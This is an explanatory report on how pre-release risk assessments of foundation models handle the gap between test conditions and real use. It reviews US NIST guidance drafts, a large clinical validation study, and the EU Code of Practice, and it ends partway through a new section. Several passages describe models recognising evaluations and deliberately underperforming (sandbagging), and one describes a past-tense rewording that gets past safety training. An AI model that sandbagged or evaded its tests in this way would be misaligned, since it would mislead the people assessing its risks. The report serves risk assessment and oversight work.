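# How pre-deployment risk assessment of foundation models handles non-representative testing conditions

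## Why do tests before release differ from real use?

In pre-deployment risk assessment, a developer estimates what harm an AI model could cause, and how likely that harm is, before releasing it. This matters most for foundation models, which developers train on broad data and which they or their customers can then adapt to many uses, from drafting letters to operating software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, calls them "general-purpose AI". Companies and governments base their release decisions partly on pre-deployment evaluations, which are tests of a model's abilities or behaviour before release.

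Tests before release differ from real use because a developer has to choose the test questions before knowing who the users will be or what they will ask. The tests also have to be repeatable, quick to score and safe to run, unlike real use. For example, a developer can't let someone build a weapon to find out whether the model would help.

Risk, here as in engineering, combines the probability of a harm with its severity. An assessor needs both to compare a model that misstates a shop's opening hours once in fifty answers with one that recommends a fatal dose once in ten million.

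Assessors also separate capability, what a model can do, from propensity, what it tends to do. A model may be able to write a convincing fraudulent email and still refuse nearly every request for one. To measure a capability, assessors use elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability with prompts, tools, extra computation or further training. The setting can be artificial as long as the model performs at its best. Propensity is harder to test in an artificial setting, because a tendency that appears there may be absent in an ordinary one.

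A model's deployment distribution is the mix of users, requests, tools and settings it encounters in real use. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) treats this distribution as part of any claim that a test supports, and uses self-driving cars as an example. A maker tests a car within an "operational design domain", a stated range of places, weather, roads and traffic, and needs further evidence before claiming anything about the car outside that range. A foundation model that anyone can use for almost anything seldom has such a clearly defined domain.

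External validity is the degree to which a test result holds outside the conditions of the test. In *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) distinguish it from construct validity (whether the test measures the property it is meant to measure) and internal validity (whether the evidence supports the conclusion within the setting studied). A test can have both of these without establishing external validity. Their example is software that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The disease has visible signs, and the software agreed closely with ophthalmologists. These results don't establish whether it can guide referrals in a particular clinic, where the patients and image quality may differ.

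Because external validity is never perfect, a careful developer keeps a safety margin (NIST, the US standards institute, calls it a "margin of safety"), which is a gap between the estimated risk and the most risk it will accept, to allow for error. Suppose a developer will accept one serious failure in 10,000 sessions and estimates from its tests that there will be one in 50,000. The margin is a factor of five. If failures are ten times as common in real use as in the tests, the real rate is one in 5,000, twice the limit.

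### Five ways in which test and use differ

Test inputs are usually cleaner than real ones and come in different proportions. According to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), developers generally test with prompts that are synthetic, written by hand, or picked from real traffic because they are difficult, severe or adversarial. Such prompts are useful for stress-testing a model, but the failure rate on them is not the failure rate among ordinary users. Ordinary use also introduces errors that written test questions don't contain. Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues (2026), in *Perfecting Human–AI Interaction at Clinical Scale*, describe the voice agent that their company, Hippocratic AI, uses to telephone patients. Speech recognition can mistake the Spanish "sí" for the English letter "C", so the patient's confirmation is lost before it reaches the language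 model.

The system around the model also changes. Testers may examine a model by itself, while users meet it inside a product with tools, an interface and safeguards. Hippocratic AI reports that its main model alone had an error rate of 7.4% on passing calls to a human. The full product, in which more than thirty other models supervise the main one, had a rate of 0.07%. A test of the main model alone would have overstated the product's error rate about a hundredfold. Likewise, the product's figure would not show how well the same model works in another firm's product without the supervisors. The budget for running a model can also matter. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) discusses limits on tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. An agent's benchmark score under one fixed limit may not apply to a customer who allows more tokens.

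Users and attackers also vary far more in skill and patience than a team of testers does. Bengio and colleagues note, for instance, that putting a harmful request into the past tense can get around a model's safety training. A tester working through a fixed list of requests will miss that trick unless the list includes it, whereas an attacker can keep trying new wordings until one works.

Models can sometimes recognize that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This problem has no close counterpart in the testing of bridges or drugs. For example, a model might notice that a simulated office is unrealistic because its only employee has three emails, all about a tempting way to cheat. The model may then behave better than it would in real use, or perform worse than it can. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real deployment,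 and that experiments have shown models underperforming in evaluations, known as sandbagging.

Finally, the model or its use may change after the tests. A developer or customer may add tools, allow more computation per answer, or train the model further. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained language models further to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the original models. A company that made this change after its safety tests and reran only the benchmarks could easily miss the harm.

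### Errors in both directions

Artificial tests can make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is.

A cheap multiple-choice test of biological knowledge can overstate the risk a model poses. If a model answers questions about viruses as well as a specialist does, its developer may worry that it could help a novice make a weapon. But the questions leave out the handling of materials, the failed attempts and the judgement that laboratory work involves. An uplift study, which compares what people achieve with and without a model, would show that the test had overstated the risk if novices did no better with the model.

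That example is hypothetical, but the mechanism behind it is well documented in ordinary work. Bengio and colleagues find that automated tests in controlled settings often overestimate how useful AI systems are in practice. In one study they cite, an agent wrote code that functioned but still needed considerable human effort before it could be used in a real project. In another, experienced programmers took 19% longer on complex tasks with AI help, although they believed it was making them more productive. These results concern software and aren't direct evidence about weapons, but they show that an AI system can score well on tests and still be of limited help in practice.

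Other factors cause tests to understate risk. Developers often use red teams, groups of testers who play the attacker, and a red team with little time, money or access to the model will miss flaws that a determined adversary would find. Bengio and colleagues warn that the absence of identified risks does not imply that the risks are low. Sandbagging also leads tests of dangerous capability to understate risk, since a model that underperforms appears less capable than it is.

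An inflated test score can make a model seem more or less risky than it is, depending partly on how the model could cause harm. It overstates the risk when harm comes from the model succeeding, as when it helps a criminal, and understates the risk when harm comes from the model failing, as when it gives a patient wrong advice. A developer therefore cannot correct its whole assessment by assuming that benchmark scores are inflated and lowering them all, because that would make the assessment more cautious about medical errors but less cautious about weapons.

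Erring on the side of caution also has drawbacks. In 2025, several companies released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices seeking biological weapons. This was reasonable given what they knew, but if the true risk was lower, the safeguards blocked some legitimate researchers for little benefit.

### Sampling error and error of representativeness

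Suppose a developer runs 1,000 test prompts and sees two harmful answers, a rate of 0.2%. The figure could be wrong because chance dealt the developer an unusually kind or unkind set of prompts. This is sampling error, and it shrinks as the number of prompts grows, roughly with the square root of that number. The figure could also be wrong because the prompts differ in kind from what users will send. This is error of representativeness, and more prompts of the same kind do nothing for it. Written out, the total error has two parts:

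estimate − rate in use = (estimate − rate under test conditions) + (rate under test conditions − rate in use)

Only the first bracket depends on the number of prompts.

Suppose 90% of a model's users write in English, where it gives a harmful answer to one request in 1,000, and 10% write in languages that were rare in its training data, where it does so for one in 50. The rate across all users is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2%, or 0.29%. A developer who tests only in English will estimate about 0.1%, roughly a third of the true rate, and testing more English prompts will make that estimate more precise but won't correct the error.

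Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, draws the same distinction under the names "statistical sufficiency" and "distributional validity", and works out the statistical side for a common situation, a test that turns up no harm at all. Let p₁ be a harm rate that would count as elevated and p₀ a lower, acceptable one. The evidence in a clean run of n independent prompts is the ratio of its probability under the two rates:

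L = [(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]ⁿ

An L of 1 means that the clean run is no evidence either way, and smaller values favour the acceptable rate. When p₁ is 1 in 100 and p₀ is half that, 138 clean prompts halve the odds that the rate is elevated, and 458 reduce them to a tenth. Rarer harms require more prompts. When p₁ is 1 in 1,000 and p₀ is again half that, a clean run of 520 prompts, the size of the widely used public set AdvBench, gives L = 0.77, which is hardly any evidence. Halving the odds would take about 1,400 prompts.

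A bigger budget therefore helps up to a point, but the rates in the formula are specific to the test conditions. Kaur stresses that a measured harm rate depends on the model and also on how the testers elicit and score answers, what threat they have in mind and how they draw the sample, so the rate can change while the model stays the same.

Holding back part of the data for a final check, the standard precaution in machine learning, does not solve this either. Mukundan and colleagues point out that when researchers split one dataset at random, the same artefact can end up in both parts. The model can then exploit it in both training and testing, and score well without the competence the test is supposed to measure. A confidence interval around such a score covers only sampling error.

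### The "evaluation gap" and a study of 307,000 medical calls

Bengio and colleagues call these problems the "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's performance on tests before release does not reliably predict its usefulness or risk in the real world. They trace the gap to three limits of current testing. Many benchmarks do not measure the capability they are meant to measure, for instance because a multiple-choice format lets a model reach the right answer by a shortcut. Benchmark scores are also poor predictors of how a model behaves with real users. Finally, people use a model in so many ways that no set of tests can cover every way it might fail.

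For the limit concerning real users, they cite a medical study in which, by their account, models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 real interactions. The original paper describes something rather different from the direct comparison of test and use that they seem to describe.

*Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)*, which Bhimani, Miller and colleagues posted in 2025, covers four successive versions of a single product, Hippocratic AI's telephone agent. The agent handles patient education, follow-up calls and administrative support, but does not diagnose. The researchers engaged 6,234 US clinicians (5,969 nurses and 265 physicians, averaging 11.5 years of experience) and evaluated over 307,000 calls. Errors went through three tiers of review, in which the clinicians flagged concerns,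 the company's nurses assessed them, and physicians settled the difficult cases.

The share of correct medical advice rose from about 80% in the earliest version to 96.79%, 98.75% and 99.38% in the three later versions. Across those three, advice with potential for minor harm fell from 1.32% to 0.13% and then 0.07%. Concerns about severe harm rose from 0.06% to 0.10%, then fell to zero.

Hippocratic AI's *Polaris 3.0 Safety Constellation Architecture*, which announces the fourth version, reports 307,038 "test calls" made before release by clinicians the company had hired, and counts them separately from about 1.85 million calls with actual patients. The clinicians had real interactions with the product, but they were not its users. The paper's abstract reports no benchmark scores, so its figures cannot show a gap between benchmarks and use. They do show that large-scale testing by experts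 can expose errors and help a company reduce them, although the company was assessing its own product.

The study is more useful as an example of the two kinds of error. A year later, Mukherjee and colleagues described the same validation and reported that 99.58% of the final version's advice was correct, with a 95% confidence interval from 99.53% to 99.63%, so the sampling error is very small. But the original abstract's figure of 99.38% is well outside that interval, and the later account also has slightly different totals, 306,965 interactions and 6,527 clinicians. The company's figures for the second version differ more, at 96.79% in the abstract and 93.23% in the later paper. Choices about what to count evidently changed the results more than chance did.

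The interval also does not account for the difference between a nurse on a test call and a patient at home. The version that scored 98.75% with the clinicians had an error rate of 15.0% at keeping to the main speaker in loud surroundings and 9.3% at isolating speech from background noise. These rates measure parts of the audio system, so they are not comparable with the share of correct advice. Hippocratic AI says it worked on both problems after observing calls with patients, and reports that the next version reduced the error rates to 2.4% and 2.3%, respectively.

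## What does US guidance ask developers to do?

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2025) is voluntary guidance from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which was then part of NIST. It is mainly for the companies that first develop such models. A model counts as "dual-use" if it performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public safety, or if someone could easily modify it to do so.

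The guidance covers deliberate misuse, such as using a model to build a weapon or break into computers, but not accidents. It therefore does not cover harm from a model giving a patient wrong advice, however poorly the tests matched real use. The harms it does cover come from a model succeeding at a task, so inflated test scores overstate them.

The institute acknowledges that test conditions differ from real ones and warns that results may not apply to real situations. It also warns that a developer may be unable to match a malicious actor's time, resources or expertise, that a fully realistic test could itself be dangerous or unethical, and that cheap benchmarks can raise false alarms.

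### Two drafts and no final version

The institute published its first draft, also titled *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, in July 2024. More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented on it, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, which announced the second draft on 15 January 2025. Comments on the second draft closed that March.

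No final version has appeared. In early December 2026, NIST's list of the institute's updates included the second draft but no final text. An entry in the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, gives the status as "processing consultation" since 15 March 2025.

The institute has changed its name twice. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By October 2026, when it co-wrote NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" (SI) is the US government's current term for AI. The institute has continued to publish on testing. NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*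 was open for comment until March 2026, and NIST has also issued a document on the statistics of evaluation. The newest draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), covers uplift studies and is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

In its second draft of AI 800-1, the institute added appendices on measurement methods, chemical and biological misuse, and cyber misuse. It also put more weight on marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what malicious actors can already do with other tools.

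The U.S. AI Safety Institute's second draft, from January 2025, dropped some of the firmer instructions in its July 2024 draft. The first draft asked developers to define and document a risk threshold for each way someone might misuse the model. The second asked them instead to match each expected capability with suitable safeguards and to consider the risk in light of their "risk tolerances". The title of the practice on release changed from "Only pursue deployments where misuse risk is adequately managed" to "Adopt appropriate deployment strategies based on misuse risk assessments". If a developer could not manage the risk, the first draft told it to modify, delay or cancel the release. The corresponding sentence in the second draft omits cancelling.

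### Forecasting from models already in use

Practice 1.1 of the second draft asks developers to forecast a new model's dangerous capabilities before the model exists, using proxy models, which are already deployed models with similar capabilities. In the first draft, this step came third and relied on previously measured capabilities. The second draft adds evidence from real use: how often people misused the proxy, how useful it was for harmful or dual-use tasks, and how well its safeguards worked.

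Suppose a developer worries that an intruder could use its next model to break into a small hotel's booking system and copy the guest list. Its current model, on sale for a year, solved 20 of 40 "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text. The developer has confirmed only a handful of cases in which customers used that model for real intrusions.

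That record could mean that the model is of little help to intruders, that its safeguards are blocking them, or that the company is failing to notice them. The next model would be fairly safe in the first case and possibly quite dangerous in the third, so a developer needs evidence about how useful the model is to intruders and how well its safeguards work, as well as a count of incidents.

The developer then has to state how uncertain the comparison is. According to the institute, that uncertainty depends on how much the two models differ, how those differences are likely to affect capability, and how reliable and complete the proxy's evaluations are. If the new model will use ten times as much computation in training, the developer can expect it to solve more than 20 puzzles, but can't say with much confidence how many more. The institute describes computation, data and model size as useful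 guides with "limited precision".

The forecast might therefore be a range, say 22 to 36 puzzles. If the upper end would call for stronger safeguards, the institute suggests measuring the model more often during development and planning for those safeguards early. It also suggests giving experts access to partly trained versions, because a comparison with an old model can't reveal kinds of misuse that the old model couldn't assist.

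Under Practices 1.2 and 1.3, the developer turns the forecast into a risk assessment. It records who might misuse the model, what chain of tasks would lead to harm, and which of those tasks the model could help with. It then estimates the likelihood and impact of each scenario, compared with what the intruder could do using existing tools. If free software already finds the flaw in the hotel's system, a model that also finds it adds little risk.

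### Making up for weaker testers

Under Practice 4.1, the developer should measure what the model can do once it has been built. The institute recommends starting with cheap, automated tests, which may be enough to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability. If the results are unclear or suggest a risk, the developer should move on to more expensive and precise tests.

The institute says the developer should elicit the model's full ability in these tests, for instance by adding scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps). The developer may still get less out of the model than an attacker could. For example, a company might spend two weeks on prompts and tools for its hacking tests, while a criminal group spends six months. The institute says to "account for that gap" when interpreting the results. It does not say whether to adjust the score, and if so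 by how much, or just record the difference in effort.

The instruction also assumes that a model will show its full ability if testers work hard enough. None of the practices addresses a model that recognizes a test and deliberately underperforms.

The developer should also calibrate its tests by comparing scores with real-world observations of proxy models. Suppose the new model solves 30 puzzles. The developer can't tell what that score means for hotels until someone links puzzles to intrusions. If the old model solved 20 and investigators found that it gave real intruders almost no help, the developer has learned that a score of 20 goes with little danger, but it still doesn't know what happens at 30, because one older model supplies only one point of comparison and the relation may not be linear. Several proxies with different scores would help more. Where companies have deployed enough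 proxy models but lack information about their real-world performance, the institute suggests additional tests in realistic settings.

In the first draft, the institute wrote that if two models were similar across a broad range of evaluations, the older one's results might be a suitable proxy for assessing the newer one's risk. It removed that sentence from Practice 4.1 in the second draft, but the appendix on chemical and biological misuse still allows developers to rely on simpler methods, such as proxy comparisons, when a model is unlikely to increase what malicious actors can do.

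To test safeguards under Practice 4.2, the developer hires a red team to get around them and either misuse the model or complete a substitute task in a realistic deployment setting. The substitute has to be at least as easy as the real misuse, counting any difficulty the safeguards add, so that the red team's failure is evidence about the real attack. If the substitute were harder, a real attacker might succeed even though the red team failed.

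The institute then asks the developer to compare the red team's expertise, resources and time with those of a likely attacker. Where the team has less, the developer can compensate, for example by giving the team deeper access to the model or splitting a complex task into parts. In the hotel case, a team with only one week might receive a version of the model without its refusal training, or a description of the filter that screens requests. The team should always know at least as much about the system as an attacker would.

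Giving the test team extra help is a sensible way to use limited resources, but the guidance doesn't specify how many months of an attacker's effort a week of unfiltered access can replace. If the team still fails, the developer has better evidence of safety than an ordinary test would provide, but a success is harder to interpret because the extra help may have made the difference. The institute's advice to test several levels of access and find the lowest one at which the team succeeds partly solves this problem. If a team succeeds only with the model's weights (the numbers that define it), the result shows less danger for a product that customers reach through a web service than for one they can download.

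The institute also recommends that developers consider testing the model without safeguards, with safeguards, and inside a finished product, because results at one level can be a poor guide to results at another. This was the case for Hippocratic AI's telephone agent.

### How close is the test to the misuse?

Appendix C of the second draft classifies tests by setting, by scoring method, and by whether the model works alone or helps a person. It also describes five ways a test task can relate to the misuse the developer is concerned about. This relation largely determines what the developer can conclude from a result.

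The appendix distinguishes absolute conclusions, about how well the model would do at the real task, from relative ones, which are only about whether it does better or worse than another model or a group of people. The institute adds that evidence from distantly related tasks is fit only for uses that can tolerate a large error, such as setting a conservative bound on capability.

The appendix's descriptions imply the pairing below between relations and conclusions, though the appendix does not state it. All the tests concern the hotel's booking system.

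| Relation to the misuse | Test | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Close match | With the hotel's permission, the model tries to enter the live system | An absolute conclusion |
| Safe proxy | The model attacks an isolated copy that holds invented guest records | An absolute conclusion, if the copy demands the same skills |
| Subtask | The model only has to find the flaw in the copy's login page | After a poor result, a conservative upper bound on the whole attack |
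| Similar capabilities | The model solves capture-the-flag puzzles | A relative conclusion, or only a rough bound if the puzzles are very different |
| Simpler task | The model looks for obvious flaws in ten-line pieces of code | After a poor result, a conservative upper bound |

Suppose 20 hotels agree to the first test and the model gets into six of their systems. The developer can estimate a success rate of about 30% for hotels like these. Even with such a close match, the rate may be too low for other hotels, because those that volunteer for a security test may be better defended. The test also doesn't measure how many criminals will try, so the chance that an attempt succeeds is only one part of the risk.

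The isolated copy is safer because it puts no real guest's details at risk. It requires the same technical steps, but it may lack an employee who notices strange activity and disconnects the server, so the success rate could be higher on the copy than on the live system. An absolute conclusion therefore depends on what the developer left out of the copy.

The subtask has a simple mathematical basis. If an attack needs k steps, and pᵢ is the chance of completing step i after completing all the earlier ones, then

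P(whole attack) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

No probability is greater than 1, so a product of probabilities can't exceed any of its factors. If a model finds the login flaw only 5% of the time, it can complete an attack that begins with that flaw at most 5% of the time. Success on one step proves much less, since a model with an 80% chance at each of five steps completes the whole attack 0.8⁵ of the time, or about 33%.

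The 5% bound applies to a model working alone on an attack that requires that step. A human intruder could find the login flaw with other software and ask the model for help with the remaining steps, or could get in another way, such as by tricking an employee into giving up a password. The appendix therefore includes uplift studies. The institute says that for many tasks, testing a person and an AI system together is the only way to get a directly meaningful measure.

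If a new model solves 30 capture-the-flag puzzles and the old one solves 20, the developer can conclude that the new model is probably more useful for exploiting vulnerabilities. The appendix gives nearly the same example. Estimating the new model's real danger from that comparison requires separate evidence of how dangerous the old model, used as the proxy, was, and the estimate can be no more reliable than that evidence.

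The last relation depends on experts being right that one task is much easier than another. If a model can't spot an obvious flaw in ten lines of code, it probably can't find a subtle one in a whole booking system. But experts know what is easy for people, and different tasks may be easy for a model. A model might do badly on isolated snippets because they lack context, but better on a full system where it can run the code and see the results. The bound is conservative only if the order of difficulty also holds for the model with the tools it will have in use.

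Simple tests also become less informative as models improve, because they can reassure a developer only when the model fails them, and strong models pass. To learn much about the danger, the developer of a capable model has to test it on an isolated copy of a real system, attack a real system with permission, or run an uplift study.

### What is the margin of safety a margin between?

Practice 5.3 asks the developer, after testing, to assess residual risk (the risk that remains with safeguards in place) and to decide whether to modify or delay the release. It also suggests leaving a margin of safety, with a larger one for risks that are "more severe or less certain".

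In July 2024 the institute defined this margin as the one between the estimated risk at release and the organization's risk tolerance, but in January 2025 it replaced risk tolerance with the "anticipated real-world risk". A new glossary entry describes a buffer that a developer "may choose to leave" between the risk it measured before deployment and the deployment's actual risk.

Read literally, the glossary entry describes something no developer can choose. Let E be the estimated risk, A the actual risk after release and T the most risk the developer will tolerate. The release stays within tolerance if A ≤ T. Subtracting E from both sides gives

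A − E ≤ T − E

The left side is the error in the developer's risk estimate, which the developer doesn't know before release. The right side is how much error the developer has left room for. Better safeguards or a more limited release can increase that room by lowering the estimated risk. The first draft used "margin" to mean the right side, while the new glossary entry describes the left.

Suppose the hotel developer estimates that 2% of determined intruders would succeed with the model's help and chooses a margin of three percentage points, so it will tolerate 5%. After release, intruders turn out to have more time than the red team did, and 6% succeed. The estimate was four points too low, an error the developer did not control, so the success rate exceeds the tolerance by one point.

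"Anticipated real-world risk" could be read more charitably as the measured risk E plus an allowance m. The developer would then release only if E + m ≤ T, which gives the same decision as requiring a margin of at least m under the first draft's definition.

The wording still matters to anyone checking the decision from outside. Under the first definition, a company has to name its tolerance before it can state its margin, whereas under the second it could report a generous allowance for error without saying what limit it applied. The second draft does ask developers to document that the risks were within their tolerances, but it no longer includes a practice asking them to set a threshold for each kind of misuse.

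The draft gives no formula for the size of the margin. "More severe" and "less certain" call for different kinds of adjustment. A risk estimate already includes severity, so enlarging the margin for severe harms counts severity twice. This can be justified when a mistake is hard to undo, as when a developer releases a model's weights for download and can't take them back. Developers decide how much extra weight to give severity.

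Uncertainty is easier to tie to evidence. The documentation for Practice 1.3 includes a comparison of past risk predictions with the actual impact of proxy models, where that information is relevant and accessible. A developer could use this record to see how large its errors tend to be. If the true risk of its last five models was up to three times the estimate, a margin smaller than a factor of three would be hard to defend. The institute does not make this connection between Practices 1.3 and 5.3. The comparison also would not help with harms that have never happened, because there is no record of error for them.

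The margin also overlaps somewhat with the earlier steps. In the glossary's example, a margin might cover the additional time, resources and knowledge that malicious actors have compared with a red team. Practice 4.2 is already meant to compensate for that difference with extra access or easier tasks. A developer could count the same gap twice, or miss it because the red-team staff and whoever sets the margin each leave it to the other. It would be clearer for the margin to cover whatever the red-team exercise left uncorrected, along with what attackers learn after release, which Practice 5.3 specifically mentions.

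A developer with too little margin can also try to reduce its uncertainty. The institute suggests taking more time to improve the estimate or gathering real-world evidence through a limited release. The hotel developer might first give the model only to security professionals, who could use it to find and fix flaws. That would provide evidence of what the model can do on real systems, though not of how criminals would use it.

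### What commenters wanted changed

Two sets of comments on the first draft directly addressed the gap between tests and use. One came jointly from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil-liberties nonprofit, and the research institute Data & Society. They accepted that developers sometimes need substitute tasks and proxy models, but argued that even well-chosen ones leave the meaning of a result unclear, because a red team that succeeds at a substitute goal may not succeed at the dangerous one. They wanted developers to tell their own staff and the companies that build on their models that such measurements can differ greatly, and unexpectedly, from real risk.

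They also warned that numbers can give a "false sense of precision". Where a test leaves a lot of uncertainty, they recommended using expert judgement, scenario analysis and consultation with affected people alongside the scores. They wanted outside experts to help interpret ambiguous results because a company's employees have reasons to prefer the less alarming reading.

The second draft meets some of these requests. Practice 1.3 now suggests both quantitative and qualitative assessments, and asks developers to account for uncertainty when they communicate an impact assessment. The documentation for Practice 4.1 includes an analysis of how the test tasks relate to the risks, along with the analysis's uncertainties and limitations. Appendix C goes further than the comments by distinguishing kinds of substitute task. The practices involve experts in designing tests and anticipating capabilities,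 but they don't ask for outside experts to interpret ambiguous results.

CDT and Data & Society had asked for red teams to include subject experts and to test with the same filters, tools and scaffolding that the product would have. The second draft lists domain expertise as a factor in choosing a team and adds advice to test at several levels, including the finished product. But it also weakens the advice on independence. The first draft told developers to rely on external experts who were meaningfully independent, while the second lists independence as one of several factors to consider.

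The two organizations also objected to setting risk thresholds before knowing a model's capabilities, benefits or available safeguards, and asked developers to document how they weighed these factors. The institute removed the thresholds and asked for the procedure and criteria developers use to choose safeguards. Developers can therefore change their decision as evidence comes in, but outsiders have less to check it against.

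Stanford HAI's *Request for Comment on the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute’s Draft Document* (2024) focused on whether others could repeat a developer's tests. It objected that the first draft asked for a description of each evaluation "in enough detail to reproduce it" without saying what that involved. It proposed listing five elements: data collection, preprocessing, prompts, inference parameters (the settings used when running the model) and evaluator models (models that score the answers). The second draft lists the same five in the same order.

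The researchers thought a description alone would often not be enough, because small details of implementation can change a result substantially. They cited a May 2024 index that found that only three of 14 major developers had externally reproducible tests for intentional harm, and they asked developers to release evaluation code and data where possible. The documentation for Practice 4.1 still calls for only a representative subset of the data, as in the first draft, and does not mention code.

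A test can be reproducible without being externally valid. Another laboratory could repeat the hotel developer's puzzle test, get 30 out of 40 again, and learn nothing more about real intrusions. Stanford HAI called reproducibility "desirable yet insufficient" and pointed out that developers who can see how people use their models are best placed to design realistic tests.

They also asked the institute to account for uncertainty from testing conditions. They cited a study in which changing only the formatting of prompts moved a model's accuracy by up to 76 points, and concluded that developers should treat test performance as a lower bound on capability. The institute's revised advice to maximize performance through prompts, scaffolding, further training "or other means" is broader than the first draft's wording and addresses part of this concern.

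The score may not be a lower bound on the model's ability if the model saw the test questions in training, which can inflate the score, as the Stanford researchers noted. Even a valid lower bound on capability doesn't establish a minimum level of risk. A model may be able to solve more than the 30 puzzles it solved in the test and still give a real intruder little help if the puzzles leave out the hard part of the attack.

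## What does the EU Code of Practice require?

The EU's counterpart to the US guidance is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, especially its safety and security chapter. "General-purpose AI model" is the EU's term for a foundation model. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) announced the final text on 10 July 2025. Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the chapter online, with a statement by the experts who chaired its drafting.

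The Code is voluntary, like AI 800-1, but the obligations it addresses are legally binding. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that put models on the EU market, to evaluate their most advanced models, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act gives little detail on how to do this, and the Code sets out one way. According to the Commission's page on *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, providers that sign the Code can show that they comply with the Act by following it. Those that don't sign must still comply and show it by other means.

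A systemic risk comes specifically from the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely through the EU market. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The chairs wrote the chapter assuming it would apply to about 5 to 15 providers, and warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years.

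Each of these providers must assess at least four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; help with large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of human control over the model. AI 800-1, by contrast, covers only deliberate misuse. Loss of control can happen without a malicious user, so these providers must test a model's propensities as well as its capabilities.

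### Signatories and enforcement

In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, reported that Meta said in 2025 it would not sign. A signatory may withdraw at any time, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

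On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on these models. Its AI Office can now demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*). The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*).

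The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they had changed their risk assessments after recent safety incidents, and was still gathering information. The newsletter also describes an open letter in which three civil-society groups urged the EU to follow up with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where needed. The groups objected that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves.

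The AI Office has limited means to check those declarations. According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. The chairs had recommended 100 for the AI Safety unit alone.

### Rules for the tests

Suppose a provider worries that attackers could use its next model to cut off a city's water supply. To test this, the provider builds an isolated copy of a water company's computer network and counts how many of the attack's ten stages the model completes by itself.

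Appendix 3.1 of the chapter requires this test to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Under the glossary's definition, an evaluation is externally valid if it is "suitably calibrated", so that its results can serve "as a proxy for model behaviour outside the evaluation environment". A provider might show this by documenting the test environment, how it differs from the real world, and how diverse it is.

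This kind of documentation is weaker than the definition suggests. The provider could record that its copy of the network has no engineers who might notice an intruder, and that it imitates only one water company, without estimating how much either fact changes the result. To calibrate a test in the usual sense, the provider would have to compare scores with events outside the test, as the US draft recommends doing with proxy models. But the glossary gives documentation only as an example, so the AI Office could still expect more.

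The glossary's examples of internal validity include using large enough samples, keeping test questions out of the training data, and repeating the test with different prompts and safeguards. Reproducibility means others can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. One way to show it is to give the AI Office the evaluation's data and code, which is more than the US draft asks for.

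Unlike the US practices, the chapter also deals with evaluation awareness. Its definition of deception includes a model "detecting that it is being evaluated and under-performing", and Appendix 3.2 requires providers to minimise the risk of this during tests. It gives no criterion for telling whether they have succeeded.

Appendix 3.2 sets two minimum conditions for elicitation. Providers have to match the elicitation abilities of the people likely to misuse the model in the scenario being assessed. They also have to match the expected context of use, for instance by giving the model the same tools and scaffolding. That context includes any product the provider is planning or considering, as well as products already built on similar models, if the provider knows of them and can't rule out a similar use of its own model.

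The EU chapter tells developers to close the gap between their testers and real attackers, which may not be possible, whereas the US draft tells them to "account for" it. Appendix 3.4 gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations. The chapter's rules on protecting models from theft describe a capable non-state attacker as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. If the water company's attackers are like that, a month of testing won't match their effort. The testers do have some advantages, such as access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

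The second condition also has a gap, because a customer may connect the model to a tool that the provider never considered and that nobody has used with a similar model. The provider can't match a context it doesn't know about, so it has to allow for this in the safety margin.

### The safety margin in Measure 4.1

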